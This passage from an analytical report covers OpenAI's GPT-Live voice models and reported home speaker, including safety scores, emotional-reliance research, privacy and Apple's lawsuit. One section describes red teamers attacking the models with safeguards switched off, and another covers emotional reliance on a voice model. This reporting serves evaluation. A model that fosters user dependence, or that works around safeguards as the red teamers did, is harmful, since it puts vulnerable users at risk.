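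| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not listed | not listed | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not listed | not listed | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The largest gains on real users' prompts were in the illicit behaviour category. On synthetic prompts, both models improved in every category, though mental health remained the weakest.

Only two scores fell. GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance went from 0.88 to 0.82, and GPT-Live-1 mini's score for sexual content went from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI says neither change is statistically significant, but it doesn't give the number of prompts. By a rough calculation that treats the two models' results as independent, the fall in the emotional reliance score would have been significant with about 270 prompts or more, so the set was probably smaller. With 200 prompts, the result would be consistent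 with anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.01. The test therefore doesn't show that GPT-Live-1 got worse, but it gives only weak evidence that it didn't.

OpenAI's choice of prompts also favours the new models, because it built each category around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled well. A new model that failed just as often overall, but on different prompts, would score better on this set. Some of the gains are therefore probably smaller than they appear, and the lower score on emotional reliance is a little more worrying. The scores are not estimates of how often GPT-Live gives an unsafe reply in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out.

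### What the scores can miss

GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance rose by 19 points on synthetic prompts and fell by six on real ones. OpenAI explains such differences in general by saying that synthetic prompts contain clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. It adds that failures on the real prompts can be subtler and less severe.

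A synthetic prompt might have the user say, "Promise me you'll never leave me." The model can learn to answer kindly and remind the user that it is an AI. A real user might mention, after an hour of pleasant talk, that she skipped dinner with her sister to keep chatting. A warm reply would sound harmless, but graders could reasonably disagree about whether it was.

The system card doesn't specify whether the graders heard the replies or only read them. If they only read them, they would give "I'm always here for you" the same score in a brisk voice as in a tender one, and they could not penalise a sigh, a whisper or a badly timed "mhmm". The launch announcement calls the tests "audio-native", but that could describe only the prompts. The model itself may not have heard the real users' recordings, because OpenAI mentions transcribing them before it mentions generating the response.

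The tests only partly cover long conversations. The real prompts often include earlier conversation, but OpenAI describes evaluating the response rather than the whole exchange. A user can become dependent on ChatGPT over weeks without any single reply breaking a policy.

Red teamers, people inside and outside OpenAI who were paid to attack the models, may have caught some of the problems that the scores miss. They worked in several languages with the system-level safeguards switched off. They began before the models had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. Early on, they found that sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work. OpenAI writes that later rounds confirmed its fixes were "robust", but gives no figures.

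### Delegated work and imitated voices

OpenAI ran the tests with delegation switched on, as in ChatGPT, so GPT-Live could pass questions to a text model with its own safety training and safeguards. A good score may therefore partly reflect the text model's behavior. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered the voice models without delegation and decided that neither could plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures.

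These inherited safeguards have two likely weak points. A text model that reads only a transcript, as in the developer version, can't detect that a caller sounds drunk, frightened or very young. The voice model might also drop a warning about a medicine's dose when it rephrases the answer. GPT-Live's own speech checks have to catch these cases.

OpenAI's cybersecurity safety case also relied on the fact that the models lacked broad tools and could not run code themselves. OpenAI promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. It has since given GPT-Live plugins and newer text models, and replaced the first version with GPT-Live-1.1 in ChatGPT, so the current product is not quite the same as the one that received the July scores.

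A model that takes in and produces sound could imitate people. The *GPT-4o System Card* listed unauthorised voice generation and speaker identification among the risks of OpenAI's first such model. GPT-Live uses only preset voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has added safeguards to stop it from imitating real people. The red teamers found that the models mostly followed the policy on voice cloning and impersonation before OpenAI added any specific fix.

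Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also put SynthID, an inaudible watermark, in supported audio from GPT-Live. Anyone can check a supported file with its public verification tool. That could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, but it won't protect someone who has to decide during a fraudulent call whether to believe it.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers. Parents can turn ChatGPT Voice off for a teenager, and those with a linked account may get a notification if the system finds signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) notes that teenagers whose parents have not linked an account still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but nobody is notified.

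Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens between July and September and judged it an "unacceptable risk". *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to Robbie Torney, the nonprofit's head of AI programmes, the teen version didn't behave very differently from the previous ChatGPT in alerting parents, avoiding the role of a friend or helping with learning. Alerting parents and avoiding the role of a friend bear directly on voice, but the assessment covers ChatGPT for Teens as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-Live.

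### Emotional reliance on the earlier voice mode

OpenAI was concerned about dependence before GPT-Live. During early testing of GPT-4o, it noticed people using language that suggested they were "forming connections with the model", according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024). OpenAI then ran two studies of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode.

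*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the first, language models searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or using pet names. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses. For most of the heavy users, a given cue rarely or never appeared. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth, and in more than half of their conversations for a few people.

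In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. People may choose voice when they want to chat and text when they want help with a task such as writing a spreadsheet formula, so the difference doesn't show that voice makes people emotional.

The second study was a randomised trial, which avoids this problem by assigning people to voice or text. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and divided them among nine conditions:

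| | Personal topics | Non-personal topics | Any topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice with an engaging personality | about 109 people | about 109 | about 109 |
| Voice with a neutral personality | about 109 | about 109 | about 109 |
| Text only | about 109 | about 109 | about 109 |

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In this trial, ChatGPT's text replies contained more emotional cues than its replies in either voice. This supports the idea that people's reasons for choosing voice explain much of the difference on the platform.

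The first reports, in March 2025, were fairly favourable to voice. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, Phang and colleagues found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with either voice than with text. The advantage shrank or reversed with longer use, and OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) called the effects "mixed". But that October, Fang, Liu and colleagues revised the abstract of the trial's full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), to report no significant effect of voice or text.

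The revised conclusion seems safer because the type of chatbot can change how long people use it, so adjusting for time spent may undo the fair comparison that random assignment created. In *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, Hamada and Gu (2026) also warn against adjusting for anything that happens after assignment. They read the trial as finding no significant effect of voice on loneliness or on contact with real people.

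Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most became more dependent on it and had less contact with other people. The trial can't show which came first, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and people who are becoming isolated may talk to ChatGPT more. The most common condition in that top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is the closest to how people use ChatGPT Voice at home.

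Participants were on average less lonely at the end, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have been the cause. More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish, and those who became bored or upset may have been more likely to leave. The trial also used Advanced Voice Mode, not GPT-Live, whose more natural conversation could have a stronger effect.

### Newer studies and OpenAI's monitoring

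Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support as better only if they had chosen it. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally wanted a person.

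The same paper reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The study had the same number of participants (981) and the same three kinds of topic as the 2025 trial, so it is almost certainly a new analysis of the same people rather than independent confirmation.

Whether chatbots relieve loneliness may depend on what they are compared with. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Those who texted a fellow student each day became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

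Voice assistants may help some people who have little company. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In a 12-week study of 50 older adults in chronic pain, loneliness fell significantly in the group that used the more elaborate of two voice-assistant routines. Both studies are small, and the first didn't assign people to use the speaker, so healthier or more sociable people may have used it more.

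None of this research tested GPT-Live. At launch, OpenAI promised "longer-term measurement and post-launch monitoring" of emotional reliance, building on its work with MIT, but it has not yet published any results. If emotional use is as concentrated as it was in 2025, the average across all voice users could stay flat while a small group became much more dependent, so OpenAI would need to report on its heaviest users separately.

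## The device, from the purchase of io to the end of 2026

OpenAI has confirmed very little about the device that its new audio models were meant for. In 2025 it bought io, the hardware startup of former Apple designer Jony Ive. It has since told a court that the first product is not an earpiece, won't be called "io" and won't reach customers before the end of February 2027. Reports of the device's shape, price and features all rely on anonymous sources. OpenAI had hoped to unveil the device in the second half of 2026, but does not appear to have done so by 5 December.

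### Official statements, court documents and leaks

| Date | Event or claim | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May 2025 | OpenAI announces the purchase of io | Official statement |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff about a pocket-sized device without a screen, to ship by late 2026 | Anonymous report of a staff call |
| July 2025 | OpenAI completes the purchase | Court document |
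| Summer 2025 | Researchers tell staff that the first device will take in its surroundings through audio and video | Anonymous report |
| September 2025 | OpenAI is aiming for late 2026 or early 2027 | Anonymous report |
| January 2026 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects an unveiling in the second half of 2026 | Official statement |
| 9 February 2026 | The device will not ship before the end of February 2027 | Court document |
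| February 2026 | The device is a speaker with a camera, priced at $200 to $300 | Anonymous report |
| 23 April 2026 | A judge bars OpenAI from using the name "io" | Court document |
| July 2026 | The speaker is portable and has parts that move; its design is final | Anonymous reports |
| August 2026 | The speaker is shaped like a doughnut and costs more than $300 | Anonymous report |

Most accounts put the price of io at $6.5 billion, but Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) gives $6.4 billion. The io staff became OpenAI's hardware group, which had more than 400 employees by July 2026, according to Forlini and Herrera's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (2026). Ive works outside the group, at his own design firm, LoveFrom, which designs the products. OpenAI's engineers have to make them work. Some OpenAI employees have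 complained that LoveFrom is secretive and slow to revise its designs, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera*, a summary of The Information's February report.

OpenAI first hoped to ship the device by late 2026 and to reach 100 million units faster than any company had with a new product, according to MacRumors' (2025) summary of the leaked staff call. By September 2025 the target shipping date had widened to late 2026 or early 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025).

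In January, Lehane said OpenAI was "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*. He called that only the "most likely" timeline and did not promise that the device would go on sale that year. Many later accounts of his remarks were less cautious. By July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was writing in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* that OpenAI was "set to unveil" the device.

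Three weeks after Lehane spoke, OpenAI said in a court filing quoted by Complex that the device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027". It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials. That date is the earliest the device could ship, though news reports often treat it as a launch date. OpenAI also had a legal reason to make the launch sound distant. IYO, a startup with a $999 custom-fitted earpiece, had sued over the similarity between its name and io's, and OpenAI was arguing that it had no product on sale that anyone could confuse with IYO's.

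OpenAI decided in early February to drop the io name, but the judge was not convinced that the decision was permanent. Her *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that a company called Weynorth Limited had applied for eight similar trademarks and that OpenAI had not said whether it was connected to that company. The ruling probably doesn't affect the device's schedule, since OpenAI had already planned to choose another name and announce it later, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*.

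The most recent reports on timing are from July. According to MacRumors' *Apple's OpenAI Lawsuit Threatens iPhone Rival Plans* (2026), a person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that OpenAI still expected to announce the device in 2026 and release it in 2027, but that a lawsuit from Apple could change this. OpenAI has less than four weeks left to meet Lehane's timeline.

### How the reported product changed

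In February, The Information described a speaker that had a camera and could take in objects on a nearby table and conversations in the room. People could use its facial recognition to buy things. According to MacRumors' summary, OpenAI had told employees the speaker would watch its users and suggest actions, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting.

Bloomberg reported in July that the speaker would have a camera and no screen, as previously reported, and a rechargeable battery so that users could carry it between rooms. It would also have mechanical parts that move on their own to give "a sense that it is alive", in the words that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. The speaker would control household appliances, play media, answer messages and draw on personal information such as the user's emails. A week later, a source told Forlini and Herrera that the design was final.

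In August, reports described the device as a doughnut-shaped speaker. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) puts the price above $300, and Pandey (2026), in *OpenAI's first smart speaker could come with a bizarre doughnut design*, gives a range of $300 to $400. The midpoint of that range is 40% higher than that of the range reported in February. OpenAI has not announced a price, and the sources may have known of different plans.

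Except on price, the accounts since February mostly add detail and don't contradict one another. The "pocket-sized" device described in May 2025 is harder to reconcile with a home speaker. MacRumors presumes that they are the same product, but Altman may have been describing another device in the planned family, which could also include glasses and a lamp. OpenAI is reportedly developing a smartphone too. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects its mass production to start in the first half of 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026).

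That article, a summary of earlier reports, also says the speaker will use GPT-Live for conversation. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The claim is plausible because GPT-Live fits the January report's description of the device's audio model, but a speaker released in 2027 could well run on a later version.

The camera would also need live video, which GPT-Live still lacked at the end of October. The developer version works around this by having a text model describe each picture. That could identify an object on a table but would probably be too slow to follow what people in a room are doing.

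### What a speaker in a room needs from an audio model

ChatGPT users usually hold the phone or sit at the computer they are talking to, and they open the voice feature on purpose. A speaker on a shelf has to pick up speech from farther away and detect when someone is talking to it. OpenAI has not explained how its device will do this, but the acoustic problems are well known.

Distance is the simplest of them. In the open, the power of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so a voice from three metres away reaches the microphone with a hundredth of the power it would have from 30 centimetres. The noise from a kettle next to the device stays the same, so a voice that was 100 times as powerful as the kettle at 30 centimetres is only equal to it at three metres.

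Walls and furniture also reflect the voice, and in an ordinary living room the reflections take around half a second to die away. That is about six of Moshi's 80 ms frames, so the model would still receive traces of one word during the next word or a short pause.

Smart speakers usually have several microphones to reduce these problems. If two microphones are seven centimetres apart, a voice from one side reaches the nearer one about 0.2 ms before the other. Software can use such differences to strengthen sound from one direction and weaken sound from elsewhere. The model also needs training on distant, echoing speech, as Chen and colleagues' model needed training with background noise.

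A speaker that listens all evening also picks up phone calls, dinner conversation and the television. Suppose someone asks it for a train to Leeds, and someone else calls from the kitchen, "What time does it get in?" The question could be for the device or for the person who asked about the train, and neither the words nor the direction of the voice shows which. A camera might help by showing which way people are facing, but not if one of them is in another room. Even on a phone, GPT-Live may answer people who are talking to each other.

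Most smart speakers avoid this problem with a small program that listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and ignores everything else. OpenAI has a financial reason to use a similar filter. At the developer price of $0.05 a minute, running GPT-Live around the clock would cost $72 a day. Even at a small fraction of that, the revenue from a speaker priced at a few hundred dollars could hardly cover years of continuous use. A small program on the device will therefore probably have to decide when to start the large model, and if it starts the model too late, the model will miss the beginning of the question.

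The device's own voice is a bigger problem for a full-duplex model than for a turn-based one. Write *p* for the sound that the loudspeaker plays, *u* for the user's voice and *n* for noise. The microphone receives

*m* = *u* + *h* ∗ *p* + *n*

where *h* ∗ *p* is the played sound after the casing and the room have changed it. An echo canceller knows *p*, estimates *h* and subtracts the result. Whatever it gets wrong remains in the signal, mixed with the user's voice.

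Even a small error matters because the loudspeaker is so close to the microphone. If the two are five centimetres apart and a user speaking as loudly as the device is three metres away, the device's voice reaches the microphone with 3,600 times the power of the user's. A canceller that removes 99.9% of that power leaves an echo 3.6 times as powerful as the user's voice. Real designs do better by shielding the microphones and pointing the loudspeaker away from them, but the margin is small. The model may mistake the leftover echo for an interruption and stop talking, or miss a real interruption that the echo drowns out.

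A turn-based speaker can partly avoid this by listening only for its wake word while it talks. A full-duplex model has to pick up an "mhmm" or a "no, Thursday" while it is talking. The canceller has the most trouble improving its estimate at those moments, because the user's voice is mixed into the echo it is measuring. The reported design would make this harder, because the estimate of *h* goes out of date whenever someone carries the speaker to another room or one of its parts moves, and a motor close to the microphones adds noise.

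The last demand is that the device start conversations itself. ElliQ, a moving tabletop device for older adults that went on sale in 2022, already does this several times a day with jokes or questions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes. But a device that may speak at any time has far more chances to speak at the wrong time. A model that chose 12.5 times a second whether to speak, as Moshi does, would make 720,000 choices in a 16-hour day. If it wrongly started talking at one in 100,000 of them, it would interrupt the household about seven times a day.

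GPT-Live splits the work between a voice model and a text model, which could make this easier. For the bedtime suggestion, the text model could check the calendar and send the voice model a sentence to say aloud, so the voice model would only have to choose when to say it. That is still difficult, because at ten in the evening the user might be free to listen, on the phone, or putting a child to sleep in the same room.

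The reported face recognition might partly replace the on-screen button that ChatGPT Voice users tap to approve an action. It could identify who is asking for a purchase, but it would not confirm that the person had agreed to buy anything.

Google's experience suggests that a voice device needs more than good conversation. In June 2026 it released a speaker designed for its Gemini models, and reviewers praised the more natural conversations but found that it ignored some questions and sometimes got confused, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. He doesn't say whether the cause was the microphones, the model or something else.

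### A camera and microphone in the home

The main objection to the device is that people would not know what it was recording. Elena Wagenmans, whose company TAYA sells an AI necklace without an always-on mode, told Forlini and Herrera that people find it "really uncomfortable" to have to ask. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point applies especially to guests, who didn't choose the device and may not know it has a camera.

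The features that would make the speaker useful also need the most data. It can't suggest an early night without knowing about a meeting the next morning, or recognise a buyer without storing some record of that person's face. A mute switch or camera cover would reassure people, but using either one would disable the feature that sets the product apart.

Altman has given only a general answer. In an interview alongside Ive in November 2025, he said "You trust it over time" and praised the device's "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". The two men have also called it "peaceful", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports Altman's promise that it would bring peace and calm instead of stress. These remarks describe how the device should feel to its owner, but they don't cover whether the speaker would process sound and pictures at home or send them to OpenAI, how long the company would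 keep them, or how a visitor could refuse.

Some people may not trust OpenAI whatever the answers are. "A beautiful object does not solve a trust deficit", Gary Sheng, who runs an AI agency, told Forlini and Herrera. In the most popular comments under MacRumors' July article, readers said they would never let an OpenAI camera into their homes. Readers of an Apple news site are not typical buyers, so their comments don't show how common this objection is. Millions of people already own speakers that listen for a wake word, which suggests many will accept a microphone at home if it is useful enough.

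There is less evidence on whether people will want to talk to the device in front of others. Christoffel avoided ChatGPT's voice mode because he was rarely alone. A home speaker avoids the awkwardness of talking to a machine on a train, but not in front of a partner or flatmate. It also answers aloud, so everyone in the room can hear a message it reads out or its answer to a question about a medical test. On a phone, the user could type the question and read the answer silently.

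Neither Altman nor Ive seems to have answered this objection directly. The portable design may help a little, because owners could take the speaker into another room. They could also keep using the ChatGPT app for anything private, but then they would use the speaker only for things they don't mind others hearing.

### Apple's lawsuit and the launch

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, two days after GPT-Live came out. The suit concerns hardware, so it doesn't threaten the voice model. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI, its io subsidiary and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer.

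Apple (2026) alleges a "pattern of theft" by former employees. Forlini and Herrera report that the disputed material includes technical specifications, details of unreleased products and information about Apple's suppliers. Apple also accuses OpenAI of questioning job candidates about secret projects and asking them to bring prototypes to interviews.

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, says in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California law allows OpenAI to hire hundreds of Apple's employees. But he says it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and the company was using them.

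On 3 August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction that would bar OpenAI and the two employees from acquiring, using or disclosing the disputed information while the case continued, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case*. 9to5Mac reported that Apple argued the matter was urgent because each day gave OpenAI more time to build the information into its products, where it would be harder to remove.

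OpenAI answered the same day in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), writing that "we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". It said that Liu still had access to Apple files because Apple had failed to remove it, and that Apple staff had asked for his help after he left. The messages it published show former colleagues asking him technical questions in January, February and March. But OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and they don't address the claims about job interviews or suppliers. On 5 August OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case.

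Apple fared better in the dispute over evidence. On 31 August, it accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, according to Axios. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that in October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken". The judge's remark was not a finding that OpenAI had destroyed evidence.

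On 14 October, the day of a hearing on the injunction and on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, OpenAI accused a former employee of taking confidential files about an unreleased product and giving the information to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports the accusation and OpenAI's request for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. MacRumors adds that the employee had come from Apple and returned there after six months, and that OpenAI counted more than a hundred files. The accusation might strengthen OpenAI's position in a settlement, but it wouldn't excuse any use of Apple's secrets.

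The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple's injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices. A company can promise not to use material it denies having, so AppleInsider's headline overstates the promise by presenting it as close to an admission that OpenAI has the secrets. It is unclear whether the judge has since issued the injunction or ruled on dismissal.

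If OpenAI's denial is accurate, the promise should have little effect on its work. But if the speaker does depend on something of Apple's, changing the finished design would require new parts and new tests only a few months before the earliest shipping date. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Cardozo, told Forlini and Herrera that the case was more likely to "slow, compartmentalize, and reshape" the project than to end it. OpenAI might have to keep certain employees off the project, redo some engineering or replace a supplier.

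The suit could also cause delays even without a ruling. Gurman argued in July that it was already discouraging Apple engineers from interviewing at OpenAI and making suppliers wary. That would probably hurt the later products more than the speaker, which was reportedly far along when Apple sued.
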